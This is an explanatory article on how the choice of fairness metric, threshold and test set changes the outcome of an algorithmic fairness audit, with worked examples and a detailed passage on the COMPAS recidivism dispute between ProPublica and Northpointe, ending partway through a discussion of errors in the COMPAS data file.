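# How the choice of fairness metric and dataset changes the result of a fairness audit

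## What a fairness audit measures and what it takes as given

A fairness audit tests whether a model treats groups of people differently. The auditor runs the model on records of people, compares its outputs or errors between groups such as men and women, and reports a verdict or the gap between groups. Courts use models to score defendants, banks to score loan applicants and hospitals to score patients. Some places require audits by law. New York City, for example, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* that such laws require an audit but offer little guidance on how to judge its evidence.

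Judging whether a model is fair is hard because the result depends on choices the auditor makes before testing anything. There are dozens of metrics for how differently a model treats groups. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source toolkit with more than 70 of them and states that no single one suits every context. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) applies the best-known definitions to one case study, which was fair under some and unfair under others. The result also depends on the data, since the same model can fail on one set of people and pass on another.

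### Inputs and output

An auditor has to choose a model, a test set, labels, groups, a decision threshold, a fairness metric and a tolerance. The test set is the data on which the auditor computes the metric. Each record has a label, which is a recorded outcome such as re-arrest within two years or repayment of a loan, and the auditor checks the model's prediction against it. Most models output a score, and a score above the decision threshold counts as a positive prediction. The fairness metric expresses one definition of fairness as a number, usually a gap or a ratio between groups. The tolerance is the largest gap that passes the audit.

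Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran an audit with all these parts. They gave Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight language model, 20,000 Californian census records written as text and had it classify each person as employed or not. They set the threshold so that the model classified about 45% of people as employed, close to the real employment rate, and set the tolerance at 0.05. Women and men differed by 0.0567 in the share classified as employed and by 0.0515 in error rates, so the model failed on both measures. When they ran the same model in FP8, a compressed number format common in deployment, the gaps fell to 0.0417 and 0.0394, and the model passed.

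The compressed model selected 54% of people, but when Zhang and Chu held the number selected at its original level, the gap in selection was again too large, so compression had not made the model fairer. In their planned, unweighted tests, changing only the arithmetic and not the model's weights flipped no verdicts. For every pass-fail verdict that did flip at the original thresholds, the sampling interval already contained the tolerance. A gap of 0.0515, for example, was weak evidence that the model exceeded the tolerance of 0.05.

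The threshold for flagging a system is hard to set because even a perfectly fair system shows some disparity by chance, and how much depends on the population. Jafta and colleagues simulated cities in which they knew which systems were fair. A threshold borrowed from another population wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of the fair systems, when the intended rate was 5%. Calibrating each audit on its own population reduced false alarms to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but it also reduced the already low share of unfair systems caught, from 27.4% to 22.4%.

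In addition to pass and fail, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) includes an inconclusive result for when the auditor has too few queries to decide. This result was frequent on Adult, a census income dataset, for a metric that uses only people with a positive label. Fewer records counted towards that metric, and the gaps between groups were close to the limit.

According to Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, most technical work on fairness takes as given the goal that the model serves, the population subject to it and the set of possible decisions. An audit of a pretrial tool can establish that judges would detain two groups at equal rates, but not whether detention was a sensible option when a text message about the court date might have been enough, or whether the police had good reason to arrest the people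 in the test set. Error rates also weight all errors of one type equally, though refusing someone a loan for education probably does more damage than refusing a loan of the same size for a holiday.

The auditor also chooses which groups to compare. An audit that tests by sex and then by race can miss a problem that affects only Black women. Records may also lack a clear group for each person. In the US mortgage data that Zhang and Chu used, an application from partners of different races goes into a "Joint" category, which describes the application rather than either applicant.

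### The confusion matrix and the metrics

For a yes-or-no prediction, everyone in the test set falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix.

| | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Negative prediction | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The auditor fills in one such matrix for each group and calculates a few rates from it. N is the number of people in the group.

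| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | share of the group whose label is positive |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | share who receive a positive prediction |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | share of people with a positive label who are predicted positive |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − TPR | share of people with a positive label who are predicted negative |
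| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of people with a negative label who are predicted positive |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of positive predictions that prove correct |

Most fairness metrics compare one or two of these rates between groups, here a and b. Calibration and AUC use the score directly, so they need no threshold.

| Metric | Condition or formula | Other names |
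|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selection rate of a = selection rate of b | independence, statistical parity |
| Impact ratio | rate of favourable outcomes in a / the same rate in the most favoured group | |
| Equalized odds | FPR of a = FPR of b, and FNR of a = FNR of b | separation, error rate balance |
| Equal opportunity | TPR of a = TPR of b | |
| Predictive parity | PPV of a = PPV of b | |
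| Calibration | at every score s, the chance of a positive label is the same in a and b | closely related to sufficiency |
| AUC | chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, compared between groups | |

The same selection rates can pass a fairness test based on their difference and fail one based on their ratio. Rates of 5% and 3.2% differ by 1.8 percentage points, which is within a tolerance of 5 points, but their ratio is 0.64, which is below the 0.8 that US hiring practice uses as a rule of thumb.

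A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose that only two scores lie above the threshold, 0.6 and 0.9, and that each matches the actual outcome rate in both groups. If 90% of the selected people in one group score 0.6 and 90% of those in the other score 0.9, the groups' PPVs are 0.63 and 0.87.

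Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, criticize demographic parity for ignoring the label. A bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. A model that predicted every outcome perfectly would fail it whenever base rates differ. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity instead, both of which a perfect predictor always satisfies. Mitchell and colleagues object that if the labels are wrong, and more wrong for one group than another, a metric that relies on them inherits the error. They also connect equalized odds, which compares people who had the same outcome, to a viewpoint closer to that of the people being judged. They connect predictive parity, which compares people who received the same prediction, to the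 viewpoint of the decision-maker, who has only the prediction when deciding.

### When a positive prediction hurts and when it helps

A positive prediction from a recidivism model means "likely to reoffend" and can lead a court to detain a defendant. From a lending or hiring model, it usually means "will repay" or "worth an interview", and the person wants it. So when a model gives positive predictions to half of one group and a third of another, the second group is worse off in lending and better off in court. A false positive in recidivism scoring is someone who was rated high-risk but did not reoffend, while in lending it is someone who got a loan and defaulted. The lending error seems to favor the borrower, but Mitchell and colleagues note that a loan beyond a borrower's means can hurt their credit score.

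A model's subject area does not determine whether being selected helps or harms a person. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) audited a recidivism model that a large US city used to pick 150 people out of about 400,000 for preventative help. The model selected African Americans at about twice the rate of white people (0.055% against 0.028%). That gap would count against the model if the list were for closer policing, but because the list was for help, the auditors looked at the people the model passed over. Among those not selected, 5.6% of African Americans and 3.5% of white people went on to reoffend. So although the model selected African Americans at a higher rate, it also missed proportionally more of them who needed help.

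They set the ordinary false negative rate aside, and simple arithmetic supports that choice. Picking people at random would have been right 4.4% of the time, which implies about 17,600 future reoffenders in the pool. A list of 150 that is 73% correct identifies about 110 of them. Even a perfect list of 150 would leave the overall false negative rate above 99%, so comparing that rate between groups gives little information.

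*KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, chooses the fairness metric based on which error does the most harm. For models that predict readmission within 30 days, where a positive prediction leads to follow-up care, it prioritizes the missed-case rate. For models that predict deaths in intensive care, it prioritizes calibration within each group.

### One model, two test sets

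An invented example shows how much an audit's result depends on the metric and the test set. Groups A and B have 100 people each, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B have a positive label. The model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. The last column shows group B's expected counts after the auditor keeps all 20 people with a positive label and draws 20 of the other 80 at random.

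| | Group A | Group B | Group B, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| True positives | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| False positives | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| True negatives | 40 | 64 | 16 |
| TPR | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| FPR | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| PPV | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

On the original data, the model satisfies equalized odds exactly but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. It selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a ratio of 0.64. Its positive predictions are correct 80% of the time for group A and 50% for group B. If a positive prediction is a job offer, group B is at a disadvantage. If it is a high-risk rating, group A is at a disadvantage, because the favourable outcome is then a low-risk rating. 50% of group A and 68% of group B receive one, which gives group A an impact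 ratio of 0.74.

After resampling, the same model passes all three tests. Two formulas, which Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use to study how fairness changes when base rates do, explain why:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

PPV = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

The base rate appears in both. In the example, each extra point of base rate adds TPR − FPR = 0.6 points to the selection rate, so a 30-point difference in base rates produces the 18-point gap in selection. The error rates don't include the base rate, because each is calculated only among people who share a label. Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalized odds and the AUC within each group do not change when only base rates change. A useful model that satisfies demographic parity at one pair of base rates will fail it at another,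 unless both groups' selection rates happen to change by the same amount.

The proof assumes that, within each group, rebalancing the dataset doesn't change the distribution of the model's predictions for people with a given label. Random resampling meets this assumption. If an auditor instead balanced group B by keeping only the 20 most obvious negatives, the false positive rate would change too.

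No other model could have passed all three tests on the original data. When base rates differ, a model can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity only if it makes no false positives. This conflict is central to the argument over the COMPAS recidivism score. A model that satisfied both metrics, even a perfect one, would still fail demographic parity, because it would select group A two and a half times as often as group B, in proportion to their base rates. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal opportunity and predictive parity can hold together if false positive rates differ. In the example, group B would need a false positive rate of 0.05, compared with group A's 0.2.

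The right test set depends on the purpose of the audit. An employer who wants to know whom the tool will turn away needs the original set, because it shows what would happen to these 200 people. The balanced version suits a developer comparing two models, because it removes the difference in base rates and leaves the model's errors. It is misleading to report a pass on balanced data as if it described the people the model will assess.

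### Three things "the dataset" can mean

Resampling changes who is in the test set, but the auditor often cannot control who gets in. Mitchell and colleagues describe the problem of selective labels: a court can observe re-arrest before trial only for defendants whom a judge released, and a bank can observe repayment only for loans it granted. Defendants who were detained and applicants who were refused loans are therefore missing from the test set. Base rates also differ widely between data sources. In the data that Zhang and Chu used, 90.2% of mortgage applications had a positive label (approval), compared with 11.6% of hospital stays (readmission within 30 days).

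The choice of labels also affects the result. An auditor who wants to know about crime usually has records of arrests. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) points out that a label of 0 in such records means only that nobody caught the person, not that they never committed a crime. In the small example, suppose that half of group B in fact reoffend, as in group A, and that the model again has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. Judged against what people did, it passes all three tests. Now suppose the police catch everyone who reoffends in group A but only 20 of the 50 in group B, at random. The model still flags 50 people in group B, but 24 of them are reoffenders whom nobody caught, and the records count them as false positives. The measured FPR for group B rises from 0.2 to 34/80, or 0.43, and its PPV falls from 0.8 to 0.32. The model now appears harsh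 on the group that the police catch less often. The selection rate stays the same because it does not depend on the labels.

Random resampling within labels changes selection rates and PPV but not error rates. Relabelling can change any metric that depends on the label, which includes error rates and PPV but not selection rates.

Someone then has to turn the raw records into a file. Bellamy and colleagues list the usual steps, including cleaning the data, turning categories into numbers, dropping invalid rows and choosing which columns to keep. They note that researchers often use different columns from the same raw data in different experiments. Filtering can remove whole groups. Chouldechova kept two of the six racial groups in the COMPAS data, and those two covered 85% of the people in it. Another step is applying survey weights, which make a sample represent a whole population. This changed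 a result in Zhang and Chu's employment audit, where the uncompressed model failed equalized odds with a gap of 0.0515 before the weights were applied and passed afterward.

### Definitions that compare people

All the metrics above compare group averages, but two other definitions of fairness apply to individuals. Individual fairness, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), requires that similar people receive similar treatment. The difference between the model's outputs for any two people may not exceed the distance between them on a similarity measure chosen for the task. *Fairness Through Awareness* describes finding a measure that everyone accepts as one of the most challenging aspects of its framework. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, requires that a prediction about a person would have been the same had that person belonged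 to another group, with everything that group membership does not cause held fixed. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour overcharges members of that race without recording race. To detect this, an auditor needs a causal model of who drives red cars and why. A group metric needs at most the prediction or score, the label and the group. Hardt and colleagues consider this a practical strength, because outsiders often cannot see a model's features or code, but they also prove a limitation, which is that two situations most people would judge differently can produce identical data on all three.

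## The COMPAS dispute, where two metrics gave opposite verdicts

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) is the best-known fairness audit by outsiders. ProPublica, a US nonprofit news organization, tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, analyzed the same data and found no such bias. Both sides' main figures were correct, but they divided the same errors by different totals.

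### What COMPAS is

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe created it in 1998 to help plan offenders' rehabilitation, and courts later used it in bail and sentencing decisions. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail. The software turns the answers into three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending, reoffending violently and missing a court date. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race is not an input, and the formula is a trade secret.

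COMPAS is still in use under the same name, but its maker, Northpointe, merged with other justice technology companies in January 2017 to form equivant, which markets the "Northpointe Suite". Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012, and in July 2016 the state's Supreme Court let judges consider the scores at sentencing if they also receive warnings about the tool's limitations.

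### ProPublica's audit

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, since the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. It matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. ProPublica counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new offense within two years. It did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date.

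ProPublica compared error rates among the 7,214 people with at least two years of records, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 white. Both sides relied on this file, which turned out to contain errors. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because Northpointe's guide says such scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies".

| | Low score, did not reoffend (TN) | Medium or high score, did not reoffend (FP) | Low score, reoffended (FN) | Medium or high score, reoffended (TP) |
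|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. So COMPAS erred harshly more often with black defendants and leniently more often with white defendants, which was the core of ProPublica's case. The score for violent reoffending showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

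ProPublica also fitted a regression to predict who got a medium or high score. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get such a score than white defendants of the same age and sex who had the same prior record, severity of charge and later reoffending.

### The replies from Northpointe and from Flores and colleagues

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. *Response to ProPublica*, equivant's statement of the company's position, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias and defends COMPAS on two grounds, "accuracy equity" and "predictive parity". Accuracy equity means the AUC is about the same in both groups.

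The verdicts differed because the two metrics divide the number of false positives by different totals. Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (45%) had a medium or high score. These 805 false positives are 37% of the 2,174 black defendants with a medium or high score. For white defendants, the 349 false positives are 23% of those who did not reoffend and 41% of those with a medium or high score. Black defendants therefore fare worse on the first metric and slightly better on the second.

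Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, three criminal justice researchers, also reanalyzed the data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They took their test of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which in effect require calibration. In a sample of 5,278 black and white defendants, they found an AUC of 0.70 for black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Black and white defendants at the same risk level also reoffended at similar rates.

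| Risk level | Black defendants who reoffended | White defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

They then predicted reoffending from age, sex, race and the COMPAS score. Once the model included the score, race added no significant information, and the relationship between score and reoffending had about the same slope in both groups.

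Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the general recidivism scale on defendants awaiting trial, when Northpointe had designed it for people on probation. This is a fair criticism of the county, but it does not invalidate the audit, because an audit of how a county uses a tool should test the people it uses the tool on. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* points out that the county used the score mainly for pretrial decisions.

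Their criticism of the regression is stronger. They considered it backwards to explain a score using reoffending that happened later. ProPublica replied that it was only checking whether race was related to the score after accounting for other factors, not making a forecast. That is a legitimate question, but it is close to what error rates already measure. Two people who both reoffended may have had very different risks beforehand, so a group with higher average risk will tend to have higher scores even after the regression accounts for the outcome. The 45% figure is therefore not independent evidence of bias.

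### Every metric on the same counts

The AUC below comes from Flores and colleagues, and the other figures follow from ProPublica's counts. ProPublica's verdict was "biased" and Northpointe's was "not biased".

| Metric | Black defendants | White defendants | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | Biased |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | Biased |
| Share with a medium or high score | 59% | 35% | Biased |
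| Impact ratio for a low score | 0.63 | 1 (reference) | Biased |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | Not biased |
| Reoffended despite a low score | 35% | 29% | Not biased against black defendants |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% | Not biased |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.69 | Not biased |

A low score was the favourable outcome, and 41% of black defendants received one, against 65% of white defendants. The ratio of these rates is 0.63, well below the 0.8 rule of thumb, but neither side based its argument on it. The ratio partly reflects different base rates, since 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended.

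The difference in PPV could be mostly chance, since its 95% interval is roughly 0 to 8 percentage points. The 6-point difference among people with low scores is less likely to be chance, because its interval is about 3 to 9 points. Under a strict tolerance of 5 points, COMPAS would therefore fail the low-score half of Northpointe's own argument that a score means the same thing for everyone. But this difference is in the opposite direction from ProPublica's complaint. Among defendants with low scores, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants, so on this measure the score understated Black defendants' risk.

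ProPublica reported that COMPAS "correctly predicted" reoffending 61% of the time overall, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. These figures are positive predictive values (PPVs), the share of people predicted to reoffend who did, rather than accuracy. Accuracy also counts the people who got a low score and did not reoffend. It was 65% overall, and slightly higher for white defendants than for black defendants.

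COMPAS does worse on Northpointe's preferred kind of test when an auditor compares men and women rather than Black and white defendants. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who reads a high score the same way for both will overestimate the risk that women pose. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

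### Moving the decision threshold

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica repeated the test, counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. The false positive rate fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

ProPublica called this disparity "starker", but only the ratio grew, from about two to about three. The difference fell from 21 points to 11. An auditor would fail COMPAS either way under any usual tolerance. Northpointe's verdict also stays the same, since 75% of black defendants and 73% of white defendants with high scores reoffended. The threshold affected how large the disparity looked, but the verdict still depended on the choice of metric.

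### Why the two metrics conflict

Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from the base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is pN, and the tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives:

FP = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend:

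FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any yes-or-no prediction, whatever the model. On ProPublica's counts it gives:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first factor, the odds of reoffending, is 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would differ by the same ratio. The actual ratio was 1.91. The slightly higher PPV for black defendants narrowed the gap, but their lower FNR widened it by more.

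Suppose that COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37.4% in both groups, which are its values for all 7,214 defendants. The identity then gives a false positive rate of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, so about three quarters of the gap that ProPublica found would remain. If both groups instead had the overall false positive rate of 32% and the same FNR, their PPVs would have to differ. The table compares these two hypothetical tools with the real one, with black defendants first in each cell and white defendants second.

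| | FPR | FNR | PPV | Reoffended despite a low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 45% / 23% | 28% / 48% | 63% / 59% | 35% / 29% | 59% / 35% |
| Equal PPV and FNR | 42% / 26% | 37% / 37% | 61% / 61% | 41% / 25% | 53% / 40% |
| Equal FPR and FNR | 32% / 32% | 37% / 37% | 67% / 56% | 37% / 26% | 48% / 44% |

The second row also shows that a tool can have equal PPV, and so satisfy predictive parity, while being badly miscalibrated at the low end. A black defendant with a low score would have a 41% chance of reoffending, compared with 25% for a white defendant.

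ProPublica tried to avoid the effect of base rates by using likelihood ratios, which divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. Its own counts show the reverse, since 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a score should change an estimate of risk, and the resulting risk also depends on the initial estimate. When base rates differ, predictive parity also makes unequal ratios unavoidable. With a PPV of 0.61 in both groups, the ratios would be 1.48 for black defendants and 2.41 for white defendants, even further apart than the ones ProPublica reported.

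### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies after someone has chosen a threshold. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.6, 60% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
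- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so:

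p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

This rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. If the score is balanced, x and y are the same in both groups. But when the groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means that everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved an approximate version, in which all three conditions can nearly hold only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In Broward County, the groups' base rates were not close to equal, and COMPAS's predictions were not close to perfect.

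The theorem depends on the label being yes or no. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a counterexample for continuous outcomes. The outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the score is 0.25 if it falls in the lower half and 0.75 if it falls in the upper half. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, so the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3. The score is far from perfect, yet it is both calibrated and balanced. The example is artificial, because group membership adds no information about the outcome once you know which half it is in. But it shows that an auditor cannot assume the conflict will appear when the score predicts a quantity, such as the number of new arrests.

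### When equal error rates allow equal selection rates

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) examines when a tool can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity. The selection-rate formula implies that when two groups have equal error rates, the gap in their selection rates is the difference in their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). This gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the tool is no better than random selection.

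They illustrate this with an invented bank that screens mortgage applicants, where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay on time. If the bank picks 30% of each group at random, it satisfies both metrics but learns nothing about who will repay. If its model has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, it selects 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. The bank could instead select 30% of each group and keep both true positive rates at 70%, but the false positive rate would be 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones.

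The paper has no experiment on real data, but we can use the Broward counts to test how much the conflict matters. For the imaginary tool with equal error rates, the formula gives a difference in selection rates of 0.12 × 0.30, or less than 4 points. That tool would pass a 5-point tolerance for demographic parity, and its impact ratio for a low score would be 0.93, well above 0.8. So two metrics that cannot both be met exactly can both be met within an ordinary tolerance. This happens here because COMPAS separates people who reoffend from people who do not so weakly that the base rates have little effect on who gets flagged. A more accurate tool with equal error rates would have a larger gap in selection rates.

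The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a test equivalent to demographic parity when an organization uses profiling to choose people for investigation. Bargh and colleagues, who address their result to regulators, argue that auditors should check whether base rates differ between groups before relying on this test, since a tool can pass it with unequal error rates or fail it with equal ones.

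### An accounting identity for total unfairness

The impossibility results show that some gap must remain, and Elzayn and Goldin calculate how much. For a yes-or-no label, they prove that a weighted sum of all the gaps equals the model's error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are distributed across outcomes. They call this product the "total unfairness budget". Their result requires a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, but not necessarily within each group. If a tool only sorts people into two categories, replacing each category with its actual reoffending rate gives a calibrated score.

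Among the black and white defendants in ProPublica's data, 62% of those with a medium or high score reoffended, as did 32% of those with a low score. Using these rates as predictions gives a mean squared error of 0.226. Black defendants were 66.3% of those who reoffended and 54.7% of those who did not, a difference of 0.116. The budget is 0.226 × 0.116 = 0.0263, and it divides into four parts.

| Gap | Black minus white | Contribution to the budget |
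|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 3.8 points | 0.0038 |
| Reoffended despite a low score | 6.1 points | 0.0078 |
| True positive rate | 19.7 points | 0.0062 |
| False positive rate | 21.4 points | 0.0085 |

The first two gaps concern what a score means, which was the basis of Northpointe's defense. They account for 44% of the total even though they are much smaller in percentage points than the gaps in error rates. This is because the identity multiplies the error-rate gaps by the difference between 62% and 32%, so they count for much less when a tool is weak. If COMPAS had been just as accurate but its low and higher scores had each meant the same thing for both races, the error-rate part would have had to grow by about 80%, from 0.0147 to 0.0263, which would have worsened the disparity ProPublica complained about.

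Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS data and three other common datasets, which cover census income, German credit and bank marketing. They trained four types of model on each, adding features step by step, and calibrated the scores overall. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell, closely matching the identity. They then tried methods for making models fairer from two open-source toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which increased total unfairness. When they penalized a model on the COMPAS data for treating people who reoffended differently by race, the gap among people who did not reoffend grew until it changed sign.

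These experiments used new models trained on the COMPAS data, not Northpointe's scores. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel out in the total, so a model with a small total can still have large gaps. The weights come from the algebra and have no moral meaning, so a regulator who cares most about false positives has no reason to accept 0.0085 as a measure of their importance. Only better prediction reduces the total, because adjusting a model without changing its accuracy just shifts unfairness from one gap to another.

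### The case for each metric

The argument for calibration and predictive parity is that a judge should be able to read a score the same way for every group. If the same score meant a 40% risk for one group and a 60% risk for another, a judge who relied on it would treat people with different risks alike. Elzayn and Goldin add that a judge who knew about the difference would have an incentive to read scores differently by race. Flores and colleagues argue that if black defendants in the data reoffend more often, an accurate test should give them higher scores on average.

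The argument for equal error rates is based on how errors affect defendants. Chouldechova shows that if everyone rated high-risk gets a harsher penalty, the average penalties for people in each group who do not reoffend differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the harsher and lighter penalties. Suppose a court released everyone with a low score and jailed everyone else for 30 days. Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who would not have reoffended, even if the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova also found that the gap in false positive rates persisted among people charged only with misdemeanors, even when she compared defendants with similar numbers of prior offenses.

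In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel raised the main objection to judging fairness by error rates. Error rates depend on the whole distribution of risk in a group, so they can differ even when a court knows everyone's risk exactly and applies one threshold to all. Equal base rates make it possible for error rates to match but don't guarantee it. Suppose half of group A has a 10% risk of reoffending and half has a 70% risk, while half of group B has a 35% risk and half has a 45% risk. Both groups have a base rate of 40%. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 50% will detain half of group A and nobody in group B, so the false positive rate will be 25% in group A and zero in group B.

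The same dependence means a false positive rate can improve without anyone being treated better. If Broward County had arrested about 1,640 more black people who posed no risk, and COMPAS had given them all low scores, the false positive rate for black defendants would have fallen to 23%, the same as for white defendants. The 805 people with false positives would have been no better off, and PPV would not have changed.

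One reply is that the distribution of risk scores depends partly on the tool. Group B's scores might cluster around 40% because its members are alike, or because the tool lacks the information to tell them apart. Hardt, Price and Srebro argue that requiring equal error rates puts the burden of poor prediction on the decision-maker, who can respond by collecting better data. Requiring calibration doesn't create this incentive, because a calibrated tool can still be uninformative. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this weakness themselves. A lender could score applicants only by neighborhood and ignore their income and credit history. The scores could be calibrated for every race and still shut out creditworthy people in poor, mostly minority neighborhoods.

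Another reply to Northpointe is that the labels record arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, Northpointe's defense is weaker than it looks, but the bias would also affect ProPublica's error rates, which are calculated from those arrests.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. This avoids a legal problem, since using separate thresholds by race to equalize error rates would probably be unconstitutional. But among people who would not have reoffended, the chance of detention still differs by race. A court can reduce that harm by changing its response to a high score, for example by offering support instead of jail.

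Neither metric measures what judges do with the scores. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (Utsav Bahl, Chad Topaz and colleagues, 2024) found that using COMPAS in Broward County reduced confinement across demographic groups but widened the differences between racial groups.

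## How the COMPAS data file changes the result

ProPublica and Northpointe used the same file of 7,214 defendants but disagreed about metrics. The scores in the file are fixed, but an auditor can test how much each side's case depended on the data by changing which defendants are included and what counts as reoffending. Correcting ProPublica's largest error changes the figures that Northpointe relied on, although ProPublica's case still holds.

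### The two-year rule

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found the error by plotting defendants according to the date the county scored them. ProPublica had arrest records up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for a full two years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. The file should have stopped there, but it also includes people scored after that date, up to 31 December 2014, all of whom reoffended.

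The COMPAS data file over-represents people who reoffended because ProPublica kept anyone who reoffended within two years, but kept other people only if it could observe them for two years. For example, a person scored in September 2014 and arrested the following March stays in the file. A person scored the same month and never arrested drops out, because the records cover only about 18 months after the score.

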